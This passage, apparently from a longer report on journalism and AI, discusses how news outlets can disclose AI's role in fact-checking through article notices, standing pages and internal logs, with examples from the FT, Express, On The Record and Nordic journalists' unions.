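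A reader who wants to act on a disclosure needs six pieces of information, but not all in the same place.

| Information | On the article | On the standing page | In the internal log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's task | If it replaced part of a person's check | Tools in use and their usual tasks | Tool, model version, date and output |
| What a person compared with original sources | In one sentence, with links | The normal routine for each kind of article | Marked-up draft and list of documents |
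| What nobody checked | Always, if AI decided what to skip | Kinds of claim that usually get no second check | The unflagged or unchecked statements |
| Who is responsible | A name | The editor in charge and contact details | Who approved the article, and when |
| How to report an error | A link | What happens to a report, and how quickly | Each report and its outcome |
| Correction records | Corrections to that article | Yearly totals and the number of articles re-examined | The cause of each error |

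The model version belongs in the log because accuracy can change with the model, but most readers would learn little from the version name. Still, more than half the people in Trusting News' 2024 survey wanted to know which tools journalists had used, so the standing page can list them.

An article's byline should name a real person. *Express*, a German tabloid that Simon describes, names the responsible editor in a note under articles written mostly with AI, which is good practice. But the byline on those articles is "Klara Indernach", an invented journalist whose initials match the German abbreviation for AI. Readers who skip the note could easily take her for a reporter.

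A strong notice can run to four or five sentences, and one FT manager worried about cluttering pages with "tiny text". A one-line notice with a button for the detail would take less space. In the study by Prajod and colleagues, most readers who preferred a one-line disclosure still wanted the detail available on demand. The visible line should contain whatever readers are least likely to guess, because many people never notice an icon they have to hover over. For the article with flagged passages, it could be, "An editor checked 6 of this article's 50 factual statements. See how."

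Two of the readers' other ideas suit checking less well. A coloured bar showing how much of the article AI contributed could be empty for the flagged article, because AI wrote none of the words, even though a tool had determined what the editor checked. A badge for responsible use of AI would be as vague as "checked by editors" unless an outside body awarded it after inspecting the outlet's work.

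Mayer warns that boilerplate notices, identical every time, "become noise". CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, reports in *If, When and How to Communicate Journalistic Uses of AI* that participants in a discussion feared labels without a clear purpose would lead people to ignore the important ones. If an outlet could move a notice to a different article without changing a word, the notice belongs on the standing page.

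*On The Record*, a student newsroom in Toronto, used to print such a notice on every story, stating that the article "may have been created with the use of AI software" and giving examples such as Grammarly. Dufourd reports in *New AI disclosure field pilot could change the way newsrooms operate* (2026) that the professor in charge didn't know which tools her students were using. Since September 2025, the publishing system has prompted students to enter the exact tools they used for each article. The professor has since learned about uses she hadn't expected, such as writing headlines.

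**Notices that nobody reads.** Prajod warns that a long disclosure could work as a "dark pattern", a design that misleads people, if readers scroll past it and assume that its presence makes the outlet open. No study has tested this. The risk is a good reason to keep notices short and rare, but a notice can be useful with few readers. The errors at CNET, *Men's Journal* and *The New York Times* came to light because a few outsiders looked closely, and a notice may be useful if even one person learns from it that nobody searched in Portuguese. Writing the notice also requires someone to find out what the editor checked.

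An outlet's standing page on AI should describe how the outlet uses it and what has gone wrong. Bay City News, in California, has a page called "Experiments with AI" that explains what worked, what was difficult and how to send feedback, according to Trusting News' *Not being transparent about your use of AI could be worse*. The page should also report how often articles are wrong, which a list of corrections doesn't show. For example, an outlet could write, "We re-examined 100 articles chosen at random and found errors in 7."

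Trusting News advises outlets to write "we typically" in their policies instead of "we always". This allows for staff sometimes breaking a rule, but a policy full of "typically" commits the outlet to very little. Outlets would do better to write "always" about a few practices they can prove from the log, such as comparing every quotation with a recording or transcript. Staff also have to know what the outlet has promised. One FT manager guessed that no more than a couple of hundred of the company's 3,500 employees had read its framework for responsible AI use. Newsroom leaders interviewed for the Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) agreed that a written policy isn't enough without training and oversight.

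The FT has promised to record its newsroom's experiments with AI in an internal register, and *On The Record*'s form records which tools were used. A log of fact-checking would also need to list the documents that a person opened. An outlet could let an auditor, or a press council that hears complaints about newspapers, pick 20 articles a year and compare their disclosure notices with the log. Otherwise, readers have to rely on the outlet's own account of its checks.

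In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act*, the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists (2026) objected strongly to the compulsory records proposed in the first draft of the EU's code of practice. An outlet that wanted to publish AI text without a label would have had to document who its editor-in-chief was, its review measures, the date of approval and the final text. The unions argued that this would allow indirect government oversight of editorial decisions, and that outlets legally responsible for what they publish should be presumed to exercise editorial control.

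Their concern is a good reason not to give governments routine access to a newsroom's records. It is a weaker argument against a voluntary log that the outlet shows to an inspector it chooses. The log can refer to confidential documents by number, so the inspector can see that a comparison took place without learning the source's name. The presumption the unions propose would protect careless outlets as well as careful ones, since both are legally responsible for their articles.

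A notice or log entry showing that nobody checked 44 statements could help a libel plaintiff argue that the outlet was careless. Keeping no record would avoid creating that evidence, but the outlet would then have no proof of the checks it did make, whether for a court or for an EU regulator. The best protection is to have a person always check the riskiest statements. If a person compares every accusation against a named individual with the original evidence, none of the 44 unchecked statements will be such an accusation.
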